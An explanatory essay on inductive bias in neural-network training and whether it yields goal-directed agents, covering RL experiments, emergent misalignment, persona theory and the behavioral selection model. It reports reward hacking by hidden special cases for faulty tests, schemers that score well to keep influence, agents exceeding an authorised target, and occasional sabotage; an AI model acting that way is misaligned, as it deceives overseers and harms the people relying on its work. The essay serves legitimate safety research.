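In *From Vision to Decision* (Wang, Sebastián and colleagues, 2026), random starting weights seem to have determined a simulated robot's target. The robot moved in an open square with two or three targets. Its network received the targets' relative positions as a list of numbers and was trained with PPO for ten million steps. Reaching a target earned a reward of 1, and each step before that brought a penalty equal to the distance to the nearest target, so the best policy was to go to the nearest one.

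The network instead learned to go to whichever target came second in the list. Wang and colleagues tested copies of the network from throughout training, each in 200 random starting positions, and the habit never went away. They report that whether a network favours the first, second or third place in the list seems to depend only on its random starting weights.

Two changes reduced the habit. Limiting the robot's speed partly corrected it after two million steps. The original robot could cross the whole square in about a dozen steps, so it probably lost little reward by going to a more distant target, whereas a slow robot loses more. Shuffling the list at every step worked much better, because the robot could no longer identify a target by its place in the list. Even so, the robot did not always go to the nearest target.

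We can't learn much about bias from either change alone, because both changed how much reward the habit could earn. The evidence for bias is the choice among places in the list, which seems to vary with the starting weights when nothing else changes. We would also misdescribe the robot's goal if we never changed the order of its inputs.

### Algorithms and hidden incentives

The learning algorithm can also determine whether a system acts to change its own future inputs. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, give the example of a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. It could raise its score by improving its predictions or by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. They call an incentive to change future inputs hidden if the algorithm would not learn to act on it even with plenty of training.

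They built two tests that are simple enough to show whether an algorithm keeps such an incentive hidden. One is a prisoner's dilemma in which a player faces its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating at the current step but lowers the next step's reward by a whole point. Always cooperating earns 0 per step, and always defecting earns −1/2. Krueger and colleagues set the learner's objective to maximising only its current reward, so the intended behaviour is to defect. A learner fails the test if it mostly cooperates.

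REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that makes rewarded actions more likely, almost never failed. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners at once. At set intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth and slightly changes settings such as the size of the learning step. With large populations, the learners often cooperated, although the game and the reward had not changed.

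Two mechanisms seem to explain this. Selection after several steps favours learners that are benefiting from their own earlier cooperation. Even when selection happens after every step, a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so it tends to have a higher reward. The researchers tested these mechanisms separately. When they used REINFORCE to adjust the learners from outside, based on their total reward over some number of steps, cooperation appeared only if that number was greater than one.

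Q-learning, with no outer process and no weight on future rewards, failed in three of five runs, with cooperation staying at around 80–90%. If each move followed cooperation and defection equally often, Q-learning would estimate the value of defecting as 0 and of cooperating as −1/2. But when a policy tends to repeat its moves, defection mostly follows defection and earns −1/2, while cooperation mostly follows cooperation and earns 0. This can bring the two estimates close together and keep the learner cooperating.

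In the other test, the learner predicts two random numbers whose average is zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. However, predicting more than 0.5 for the first number makes the second perfectly predictable at the next step. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, predicting zero for both gives an average squared error of 2 per step. Always predicting just over 0.5 for the first number raises its error to about 1.25 but removes the error on the second. Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent didn't learn to do this, but learners in large populations often did.

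Krueger and colleagues mostly prevented these failures by moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that each learner's actions benefited a different learner. This method didn't work well in a simulated news service, where population-based training made predictions accurate sooner but also changed readers' interests faster and further.

The tests show that the choice of algorithm can change what behavior training produces even when the stated reward stays the same. Defecting earns more reward immediately, but cooperating earns more over time, and the outer process can change whether training selects for immediate or long-term reward. Because the two behaviors aren't equally good, the tests don't show how an algorithm chooses between equally good solutions. In the dilemma trained with REINFORCE, the policy is a single number that sets the probability of defecting. It can't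 contain a plan or a model of the next step, but selection can still make it act as if it were giving up reward now to get more later.

### The same maze under two algorithms

A more recent comparison comes closer to changing only the algorithm. In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) trained two networks to reach a goal through six left-or-right choices in a branching maze. One learned with DQN, a deep-network version of Q-learning, and the other with PPO. The networks had the same architecture apart from their output layers, and both learned to solve the maze.

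DQN and PPO learned different internal representations of the maze. DQN gave similar representations to positions that are structurally equivalent, meaning that the task is the same from either one if we relabel the moves, while PPO gave similar representations to positions that share a best move. Only 5% of the pairs that share a best move are also structurally equivalent, so this overlap can't explain PPO's pattern.

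DQN also reuses old experience, whereas PPO learns from what its current policy does. To test whether this explains the difference in their representations, Halvagal and colleagues trained a third network with Deep SARSA, which estimates future reward as DQN does but learns from its current policy as PPO does. In a smaller maze, its representations followed the DQN pattern. The difference in representations therefore seems to come mainly from whether the algorithm learns values or adjusts the policy directly.

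Because of this control, the study is good evidence that the learning algorithm affects which solution training finds. In selected Atari games, the algorithms whose representations followed the structure of the environment also transferred better. But similarity between representations doesn't show whether a network compares possible routes or calculates the next move directly, so we can't conclude from this result which algorithm is more likely to produce a planner.

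## How language models come to act as agents

Language models become agent-like by a different route from the game-playing networks. Developers first train them to predict a very large amount of text (pretraining), then train them to answer requests and complete tasks (post-training). Post-training starts from weights that already encode a great deal about people and what they want.

Language models can now do long tasks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, times human experts on a set of tasks and fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. METR published its latest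 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies partly on the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

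These figures are rough. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks METR had at the time. The November update adds longer tasks. Most of METR's tasks are self-contained software problems that a program can score, and Faisal reports that models still do worse than people on work that needs judgment. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's internal data that horizons on real research tasks are much shorter and growing more slowly.

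A typical task that takes several hours is debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new fault. To succeed, a model has to keep adjusting what it does until the system works, which is agent-like behaviour. We can't tell from the model's score whether it is pursuing working code, pursuing a good score, or writing what a capable programmer would probably write next.

### A predictor of many characters

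In pretraining, the loss for each token is −log₂ of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. A probability of 1/4 gives a loss of 2 bits, and 1/2 gives 1 bit. The text is fixed in advance, so the model can lower its loss only by predicting better, not by changing the world.

To predict what people write, however, a model has to represent what they want. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. The model wrote that David gave her a lukewarm reference. To write this, it needed some representation of David's ambition, but no ambition of its own. On this view, a pretrained model resembles an author who can write many characters, called personas, without being any of them.

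A pretrained language model can serve as a crude assistant if it is given a dialogue between a user and a helpful AI to continue. Post-training then rewards some replies over others. According to Marks and colleagues, this mainly changes which character the model writes in the assistant's part of the dialogue. On this view, any goal the assistant pursues belongs to that character.

We can write this as an application of Bayes' rule, in which each training example is evidence about the character:

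P(character | examples) ∝ P(character) × P(examples | character)

Suppose there is a 99% chance that the assistant is a helpful programmer and a 1% chance that it is a malicious one. The malicious programmer puts a security hole in half of its programs, and the helpful one does so by accident in 5%. Each example of insecure code multiplies the odds that the assistant is malicious by ten, so two examples raise them from 1:99 to 100:99. If the user had asked for insecure code, both programmers would have supplied it, so the odds would stay at 1:99.

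Real fine-tuning needs far more than two examples, and gradient descent does not literally apply Bayes' rule. But the example predicts two results that surprised many researchers. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code and found that it then gave malicious answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, such as saying that AIs should enslave people. This effect, called emergent misalignment, largely disappeared when the training prompts asked for the insecure code.

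The prior P(character) comes from pretraining. Whether it counts as inductive bias depends on which stage we are studying. If we treat all the training as one process, the pretraining text is data. If we study post-training alone, the pretrained weights are its starting point and so part of its inductive bias. For example, either a careless or a malicious programmer could have written the security holes, so the post-training data alone may not be enough to predict whether the model will move towards carelessness or malice.

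Several findings fit this account. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, showed that reinforcement learning on reasoning models can also produce emergent misalignment. In GPT-4o they found an internal pattern that is active on quotes from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. Strengthening this pattern made the model's answers more malicious, and suppressing it made them less so. Marks and colleagues also describe work by Lu and colleagues (2025), who identified a direction in a model's activations that tracks how assistant-like its behaviour is. This direction exists before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful professionals. Tice and colleagues (2026) found that adding descriptions of badly behaved AIs to the pretraining text made the finished assistant behave worse, while adding descriptions of well-behaved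 ones made it behave better.

These findings could overstate how much post-training reuses patterns from pretraining. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that such patterns may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case the interpretable examples would be a biased sample.

### Objections to the predictor view

Some behaviour is hard to attribute to any character. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it was, answered "No", and then corrected itself. Meaningless strings of symbols can make a model comply with requests it normally refuses, although they would persuade no plausible person. Marks and colleagues answer that the underlying model is portraying the character badly, as a drunk author might. That could be right, but it protects the theory from most counterexamples, because almost any behaviour unlike a person's can be blamed on poor portrayal. A better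 test of the theory would be to predict in advance which behaviour will look unlike a person's.

A more serious objection is that the character may not be the only source of agency. Marks and colleagues contrast two extremes. In one, the network has its own aims and plays the assistant to achieve them. In the other, the network has no aims and only runs the character, as an operating system runs a program. They don't claim to know which is closer to the truth. A network with its own aims would sometimes depart from the most plausible text, and these departures would steer towards the same outcome. A model writing "I want money" is hardly any evidence of this, because characters in its training text often say such things.

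This comparison gets harder after reinforcement learning, which is meant to change the model's outputs and provides no body of text to compare them with. Anthropic, where Marks and colleagues work, says it is an open question whether post-training gives models goals beyond producing plausible text. It also suggests that longer post-training may make models less like personas, and notes that the scale of post-training already rose substantially during 2025.

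### How a motivation can cause its own selection

The behavioral selection model describes what post-training adds. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, set it out in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025). Its basic unit is the cognitive pattern, a computation inside the AI that influences what the AI does. A pattern's influence is how differently the AI would have acted without it. Training selects a pattern when the training increases that influence.

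A motivation is a cognitive pattern that favours actions it predicts will lead to some result X. X can be as narrow as a closing bracket after every opening one, so having motivations does not make a system an agent in the stronger sense. Mallen and Shlegeris use the term to predict behaviour and do not claim that the network contains a separate part for each motivation.

Their main example is a coding agent trained by reinforcement learning. Its reward in each episode is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a reward model, a second network that rates the code. The central part of their causal graph is a chain:

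1. A cognitive pattern affects the agent's actions.
2. The actions determine which tests pass and how the reward model rates the code.
3. The tests and the rating determine the reward.
4. The reward determines how much training strengthens the patterns behind those actions, and so how much influence they have when developers deploy the model.
5. That influence affects what happens in the world afterwards.

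To predict whether training will select a pattern, we work out which actions it would lead to and trace their effects to step 4. For a motivation to pursue X, we can often just find X on the graph. An agent that competently seeks reward will get it, which reinforces the motivation. The same is true if X lies further down the graph. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible in the long run can make more of them if it still has influence after training, so it has a reason to score well during training.

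Some results of an agent's actions accompany reward without causing it. Whether training selects a motivation to pursue such a result depends on what the agent can do. Suppose the agent wants a high number in the log file that records its rewards. If it can raise that number only by passing tests, training selects the motivation. If it can also edit the file, it may do that instead, which doesn't increase its actual reward, so training may not select the motivation.

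Suppose a coding task has ten tests, one of which is faulty and rejects correct code. A reward model also gives each solution up to five points. An honest solution passes nine tests and gets four points. A solution with a well-hidden special case for the faulty test passes all ten and also gets four points. A program that merely stores the expected answers passes all ten but gets no points. These numbers are invented, but such flaws are common in real training environments.

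| Motivation | Solution chosen | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Do what the user intended | Honest | 13 |
| Pass the tests by the easiest means | Stored answers | 10 |
| Get reward | Hidden special case | 14 |
| Maximise paperclips in the long run | Hidden special case | 14 |
| Pass the tests and write code that looks good | Hidden special case | 14 |

The last three rows correspond to the three kinds of motivation that Mallen and Shlegeris consider maximally fit. Fitness-seekers pursue reward or something else closely tied to being selected. Schemers pursue a consequence of being selected. An optimal kludge is a collection of narrower motivations and habits that together produce the best-rewarded behaviour, although none of them aims at reward. The motivation the developers intended is less fit wherever the reward is flawed.

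A simple formula shows how much this matters. Suppose each update multiplies a pattern's weight by e^(ηr), where r is its reward and η is a small number. After n updates,

odds of A against B = prior odds × e^(ηn(r_A − r_B))

With η = 0.01, a one-point difference at each of 1,000 updates multiplies the odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the intended motivation starts 1,000 times as likely as reward-seeking, reward-seeking ends up about 22 times as likely as the intended motivation. Repairing the faulty test would let the honest solution earn 14 points too, and the odds would stay at 1,000 to 1. Real training is less simple because updates change weights that many patterns share.

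The reward-seeker, the schemer and the kludge all earn 14, so the exponent is zero and the odds between them stay the same however long training runs. Mallen and Shlegeris say the outcome then depends on implicit priors, their term for whatever makes some cognitive patterns more likely than others, apart from the behaviour that gets them selected. The earlier arguments about counting, simplicity and speed apply here. A kludge can skip the extra reasoning that a schemer has to do, but it has many more separate pieces and may fail when a new situation requires a combination of pieces that training never strengthened.

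The persona account can be read as a claim about the same prior. If pretraining makes a helpful character a million times more likely than a reward-seeker, it would take about 1,400 updates in the example above to cancel that advantage. More post-training with a flawed reward would therefore make the persona account less accurate, as Anthropic suspects might happen. More training with a sound reward would not necessarily do so.

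Mallen and Shlegeris also discuss what the basic graph leaves out. Developers look at how a model behaves and change its training, which is also a form of selection. They may select on the model's written reasoning instead of its results. After deployment, ideas could spread between copies of a model through shared text, without changes to the weights.

OpenAI's response to one incident illustrates the first of these. In July 2026 its agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, and OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in production, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is a large change in behaviour but much weaker evidence about motivation, because a model motivated to stay within its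 limits and a model motivated to be deployed would both pass a test they could recognise.

### Narrow and general solutions

Emergent misalignment lets researchers study implicit priors directly. A model trained to give bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice only about medicine, or it could become malicious in general. Both outcomes fit the training data, which contain only medical questions.

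Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) first built cleaner examples of the effect in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned open models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take up dangerous sports. Up to 40% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, though 99% of answers still made sense. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters.

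In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025), the same group asked whether a model could learn the narrow solution at all. They added a penalty to the loss:

total loss = loss on bad medical advice + β × (change in the model's outputs on other subjects)

A KL divergence measures the change. It is zero if the fine-tuned model gives every token the same probability as the original, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Training with this penalty produced models that gave bad medical advice and behaved normally elsewhere. The network can therefore represent the narrow solution, but ordinary fine-tuning doesn't find it.

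The researchers then compared the two solutions. For a given size of weight change, the general solution reached a lower loss on the medical data and kept more of its performance when they added random noise to the change. Both results fit the biases described earlier, towards solutions near the starting weights and towards those with more volume. In a later paper, the group reported that the general change also has more effect on the model's predictions for ordinary pretraining text, which suggests that it had already become important during pretraining.

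The choice between the two solutions is a clear case of inductive bias in a language model, because the researchers could produce both and measure why training leads to one over the other. But it concerns the model's character rather than its agency, since a model can give malicious answers to single questions without planning or pursuing anything.

Three papers from 2026 test how general the result is. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tried different learning schedules to look for another solution to one narrow task. None of the strong runs had better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss, which agrees with the finding that the general solution is easier to reach. It also reports that a model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning could be used to predict how misaligned its answers would be afterwards, so the outcome depended partly on the starting weights.

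*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied the amount of misaligned data in pretraining. It used an artificial set of 96 combinations of subject and task, in which every task had an aligned version and a misaligned one. Models were pretrained for 15,000 steps with different amounts of misaligned data, then trained for 3,000 steps on the aligned versions, and finally for eight steps on the misaligned version of a single combination. When that combination used an easy task, misaligned outputs spread to 15–18% of other cases, regardless of the pretraining mixture. When it used a hard task, the amount of spread relative to the change in the trained combination rose from about 0.20 to 0.37 as pretraining included more misaligned data. In this experiment, pretraining data therefore affected how later training generalised only when the behaviour was hard to learn.

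*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduces emergent misalignment but finds it very sensitive to minor features of the training data. Response length explained most of the rapid recovery that misaligned models seemed to make after a few good examples. When the researchers matched the lengths and kept the meaning, models could become misaligned and realigned repeatedly. The paper also finds little evidence for a stable internal sign of the change. These results don't contradict the comparison of narrow and general solutions, but they make it less safe to describe the general solution as a fixed character that the model has adopted.

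### Whether models use their abilities towards a goal

A model can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't apply an ability that it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two. Their measure compares a model's average score R with the score it could have reached by making full use of its abilities:

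goal-directedness = (R − R_random) / (R_full − R_random)

A model scores 0 if it acts at random and 1 if it performs as well as its abilities allow, even if that performance is poor. The measures described earlier, such as MEG, don't correct for ability in this way.

The tests use simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In one, the model has to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block any number of times, but each measurement has a random error of about 10%. For an 8 cm block this is 0.8 cm, and averaging 16 measurements reduces it to 0.2 cm. In a separate test, the model only estimates the height of one block. Everitt and colleagues use the errors from that test to simulate how high a tower the model would build if it measured as carefully as it can.

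With three blocks, the height of a random pair averages 15 cm and that of the best pair averages 16.25 cm. If the simulation gives 16.1 cm for a model and its real towers average 15.9 cm, its goal-directedness is 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82.

Other tasks required the models to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, and then to build the towers while 20% of their actions failed at random and passages from Wikipedia interrupted them. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks. Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness, and they often took too few measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. A model's scores were fairly consistent across tasks, and prompts that urged it to try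 harder helped only a little.

This consistency suggests that goal-directedness in this sense is a property of the model and not just of the task. But the models date from early 2025 or before, and the researchers left out reasoning models because these kept inventing the environment's replies. Today's systems, which can complete tasks many hours long, may well score higher. The test also measures how hard a model works towards a goal somebody gives it, not whether it has goals of its own. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* adds that success becomes a weaker sign of good goals as models improve, because a model with bad goals may also find it useful to do well.

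### Whether errors look like a wrong goal

If a model coherently pursued the wrong goal, we might expect it to make the same mistakes each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, test this by giving a model the same task at least 30 times and dividing its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is how much the answers differ from one another. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its answers vary but their average is correct.

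Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors were. Difficulty explains part of this, since harder questions lead to longer reasoning. So the researchers split the answers to each question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. The answers with more reasoning were considerably more incoherent, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

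As Qwen3 models grew larger, their errors became more coherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors tended to become less coherent, but this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained transformers of different sizes on an artificial task, reproducing the steps of an optimizer that minimises a simple function. Larger models had lower bias and lower variance, but bias fell faster, so variance came to dominate their error.

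They conclude that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They also find ways to make errors more coherent, including larger reasoning budgets and averaging several answers. For example, if bias² and variance are both 1, averaging four independent answers cuts the variance to 1/4 and the incoherence from 0.5 to 0.2.

The measure is less informative about goals than its name suggests. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability 1 − q and otherwise always gives the same wrong one. If we score answers by squared error, which Hägele and colleagues also tried, then

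error = 2q, variance = 2q(1 − q), incoherence = 1 − q

A coding agent that sabotaged one program in ten, always in the same way, would have an incoherence of 0.9, so a high score doesn't rule out a schemer that acts only occasionally. The formula doesn't explain the main trend Hägele and colleagues found, that incoherence rises on harder questions, because more frequent errors of this kind would lower the score.

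The persona view raises a related problem, because a model might play different characters in different runs, each pursuing its own aim consistently. The errors would then differ between runs and count as incoherent, even though every run contained a coherent agent. To detect this, we would have to measure consistency within each run. The results are better evidence against one fixed wrong goal that shows up in every run on ordinary tasks than against coherent agents within individual runs. Hägele and colleagues also point out that predictors do not start out as optimizers and have to be trained to act like them.

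### Scientist AI

If agents are the main source of danger, developers could try to train a capable system that isn't an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes such a system, called Scientist AI. It combines a world model, which generates theories that explain the data, with an inference machine, which uses these theories to give probabilistic answers to questions. The system could help with research. It could also estimate how likely an AI agent's proposed action is to cause harm, so that people can block the action if the risk is too high.

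A pretrained language model also predicts, but it learns to imitate what people write, including their errors and deceptions. Scientist AI would instead treat a statement as an event to explain. Given the sentence "this drug is safe", it would consider whether the drug is safe, the author is mistaken, or the author is selling the drug. It could represent a seller's aims to predict what the seller will say, without adopting those aims.

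Bengio and colleagues rely on a training objective whose single best solution is the correct conditional probability for every question. More computation should bring the trained system closer to that solution, whereas they think it makes agents more dangerous. To keep the system's predictions from influencing events, they suggest asking it what would happen if it didn't exist or had no effect.

If training reached the single best solution, which is a strong assumption, inductive bias would have no further effect on the system's answers. The correct probabilities depend on a prior over theories, which the developers have to choose. Suppose two quantities always rise and fall together. In one theory the first causes the second, and in another the second causes the first. Both can fit past observations equally well, but they predict different results if somebody changes the first quantity.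 A system that weighs both theories should report its uncertainty, but the weight each theory gets depends on the prior.

In an online discussion of the proposal, one commenter worried that a superintelligent system might choose undetectably between several world models that all fit the data and give consistent answers. An exact calculation would rule out such a choice, but a real network only approximates the calculation, and many approximations are possible on questions outside its training data. Some could contain a search for answers that bring about a particular outcome. The proposal therefore depends on the learning algorithm favouring plain inference over such a search when both give good answers in training.

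The same commenter thinks the proposal draws too sharp a line between agents and non-agents. A network that rates chess moves looks like a classifier, but it becomes a chess player if someone always plays its highest-rated move. Bengio and colleagues accept a version of this point, since someone could repeatedly ask Scientist AI what to do next to reach a goal and feed the results back to it. They would rely on technical guardrails, security and law to prevent that.

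Another participant in the discussion suggested that training is more likely to produce a dangerous agent when the reward depends on outcomes, when those outcomes are further in the future, and when more of the world lies between the system and the result. Training on a company's share price over several years would be near the high-risk end of this scale, and training on the accuracy of each separate answer would be near the low-risk end. Today's reinforcement learning on language models falls between the two. On this view, Scientist AI's objective removes much of the reward for steering the world, so an agent has no advantage over a plain predictor. But an agent with its own reasons to answer accurately during training would fit the objective just as well as the predictor.

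## Research steps that have been proposed

Nobody can yet predict from a training setup whether it will produce an agent. Researchers have proposed experiments and proofs that could help make such predictions possible. The results would be relevant to whether training is biased towards agents, although most of the proposals are not designed to measure that bias.

### Collecting published evidence

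*Evidence Sets* (2021) proposes to infer the inductive biases of future AI systems from published experiments on deep networks, assuming those systems will be larger versions of the same kind of network. A published result goes on a list if its effect is real and persists or grows as networks get larger. Researchers can then test theories of inductive bias against the list. A theory should explain every entry, and a single contrary entry is a reason to reject it.

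In one experiment, researchers trained networks on random labels before switching to the correct ones. Gradient descent then consistently found solutions that fitted the data but generalised badly. This refutes any theory in which gradient descent always finds solutions that generalise well.

A probe that seems to find a plan in a network, like those in the Sokoban study, is weak evidence by itself. Researchers trained a language model on text after shuffling the words in every sentence, which destroyed the syntax. Several kinds of probe still found detailed syntactic information in the model. The Sokoban study is more convincing because Bush and colleagues also changed the plans and saw the network's moves change.

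The list is easy to correct. It originally included the claim that one step of gradient descent can't change a network's strategy much. A commenter replied that a network might rate two actions at 0.4999999 and 0.5000001 and take the higher-rated one, so a tiny change in the ratings could reverse its choice. The essay now has the claim in a section on mistakes and includes a new entry on sudden changes during training.

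Judgments about scale are probably the weakest part of the method. The essay's author is highly confident that larger networks will still forget old tasks when they learn new ones, but a commenter questioned this, citing a paper on how scale affects forgetting. The author also says it's unclear how well such a list can predict anything.

No entry in the list concerns planning or goals. Experiments since 2021, such as those on Sokoban and on preferences between coloured shapes, could provide the first such entries, though only for small networks. The existing low-confidence entry that gradient descent adds little or no bias of its own needs revising after Peleg and Hein's results. Experiments on many tasks would support a bias towards agents if larger networks planned more often even when they had room to memorise the answers, and would count against it if planning became rarer as that room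 grew.

### Testing path dependence

Hebbar and Hubinger defined path dependence as sensitivity to the details of training, and listed questions for experiments to answer. The simplest experiment is to train the same network with many random seeds, then compare how the trained networks behave on new inputs and how they work internally. Researchers could then vary the small details that would differ between two laboratories following the same recipe, and check whether these changes affect the results more than the seed does.

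If the finished networks differ, they may vary by degrees or fall into distinct groups. Researchers could test whether such groups are stable by taking a half-trained network, shifting its weights towards the other group's solution and resuming training. If the network's original group is stable, further training will undo a small shift, but a large enough shift will move the network permanently into the other group.

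Hebbar and Hubinger also ask how well a half-trained network predicts the finished one. Suppose 50 of 100 training runs produce planners, and an early test flags 45 of those runs and 5 of the others. Then 90% of the flagged runs become planners, and developers could use the test to stop or redirect a run early. If the network reorganises late in training and loses its early structure, only about half of the flagged runs become planners, the same share as among all runs, so the test is useless.

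One commenter suggested starting with a set of GPT-2 models released by Stanford researchers, with five runs at each of two sizes and 600 saved copies from different points in training. Researchers could use these to check whether internal components form in the same order in each run. But five runs are too few to estimate how often training produces a given property. Even if all five runs had it, the true share could be as low as 55%, at 95% confidence.

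Another commenter pointed out that low path dependence is harder to establish than high path dependence. One clear difference between two runs is enough to show that the details of training matter, but to show that they don't, researchers must establish that two models agree on practically every input.

Several later studies cover parts of this programme. Brown and Young reversed the order of training goals, and Manning-Coe and colleagues compared two routes to the same task. Bush and colleagues tracked how planning emerged by looking for plans in copies of a network saved during training, but they did this for only a single run. The missing experiment would follow many runs with different random seeds, on a task that both planners and non-planners can solve, and test whether researchers can predict from early copies which kind each run will produce.

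Evidence for or against a bias towards agents would come from the share of runs that end in planners and how much that share changes with the setup, not from high path dependence alone. If 80% of runs produced planners under every reasonable setup, training would have a strong bias towards them on that task. If minor changes to the setup moved the share between 20% and 80%, no general statement about training's bias would be accurate.

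### Making the agent structure problem precise

Altair and his team want a theorem that gives the least agent-like structure a policy can have, given how well it performs and how short its description is. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* suggests starting with simpler versions. The environments could be finite in number, time could run in discrete steps, and everything could be deterministic. The essay also lists other forms that a theorem might take:

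- Every policy that does better than average has some agent-like structure.
- The only policy with the best possible performance is an ideal agent.
- Every policy that performs well ends up containing a model of the particular environment it is in.
- No general procedure can determine whether a policy has agent-like structure.

Researchers could check a small enough version by computer. Suppose a policy has four memory states, two possible observations and two possible actions. Specifying it takes a next state for each of the eight combinations of memory state and observation, and an action for each memory state. With a fixed starting state, this gives 4⁸ × 2⁴ = 1,048,576 policies, few enough to run every one in every environment of a small class. Researchers would still have to define agent-like structure before they could score the best-performing policies for it, and such a small memory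 leaves little room for a planner. But they would quickly find out if their definition gave absurd results.

Altair's team would also like to let the number of environments grow in the theorem. Like the robustness condition, this might exclude lookup tables without requiring a limit on description length, and such a limit would itself be an inductive bias.

Even a successful theorem might miss some agents. In reply to a comment, Altair said that it wouldn't detect an agent hidden inside a policy if the agent didn't affect performance during the period measured. A schemer waiting for an opportunity would be such an agent. The theorem would set a minimum for agent-like structure, so it couldn't show that a policy has none.

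The theorem of Richens and colleagues on general agents resembles the third form on the list, but it doesn't show that the policy has a separate part containing the model. Posts in 2025 discussed the Internal Model Principle, a result in control theory about when a controller must contain a model of the disturbances it corrects.

This work is slow to produce evidence. In the earlier *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Altair listed two of the problems that matter most here: proving that success in many worlds requires something like an agent, and telling whether a trained system contains one. He expected even small results to take years, and he did not plan to train networks, because he did not believe experiments would advance his research at that stage. A commenter worried how anyone would know whether such work was progressing.

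If someone proves a strong version of the theorem, whether training produces agents will depend less on inductive bias for the tasks the theorem covers. A counterexample would be a family of short policies that perform perfectly without agent-like structure. Training could then produce either kind of policy, and researchers would still have to measure how often it finds the ones without that structure.

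### The Alignment Project's questions

*Learning Theory* is a research agenda of the Alignment Project, a research programme of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). It starts from the premise that infinitely many functions fit any training set and that inductive biases determine which one a model learns. It calls for a theory that predicts the result of a training run from a few measurable quantities.

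One proposal is to make phase diagrams of training. A phase diagram of water shows whether it is ice, liquid or steam at a given temperature and pressure. A phase diagram of training would show which kind of solution a network reaches under given conditions, such as the size of its initial weights, the order of its data or the learning rate schedule. Researchers would train networks across a grid of these conditions and record quantities that might distinguish the phases. AISI suggests recording the training loss and the learning coefficient, a measure of complexity from singular learning theory.

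The agenda's next questions are whether some phases contain mesa-optimizers and others don't, whether goals differ between phases, and how little data engineers could record during a run and still detect internal optimization afterwards. AISI knows of no earlier work on these questions. The most useful result for studying a bias towards agents would be a map showing how much of the range of ordinary training conditions leads to internal search. Such a map would be harder to make for reinforcement learning, because a policy changes its own training data as it improves.

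AISI's agenda also covers critical periods. In animals, some abilities remain permanently impaired if they don't develop during a certain period. Some studies have found similar effects in artificial networks, but AISI says nobody has systematically studied which abilities have such periods. AISI also asks whether a model learns most of its goal-like representations during a critical period.

To test this for planning, researchers could train networks mostly on one fixed maze and insert the same batch of varied mazes early, midway or late. Every network would then finish with an identical period of mixed training, so that networks given the early batch had no more time to forget it than the others. If only the early batch produced networks that plan, planning would have a critical period. If all three groups planned equally often, the timing would not matter on this task.

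Developers could use such a period to intervene. AISI asks whether a single change at the right moment is enough, or whether developers would have to monitor and correct training throughout. The first signs of planning in the Sokoban network appeared within the first fifth of training, so developers who wait for a finished model could miss the best time to act. But that was one network, and researchers would need to repeat the measurement across many seeds and tasks.

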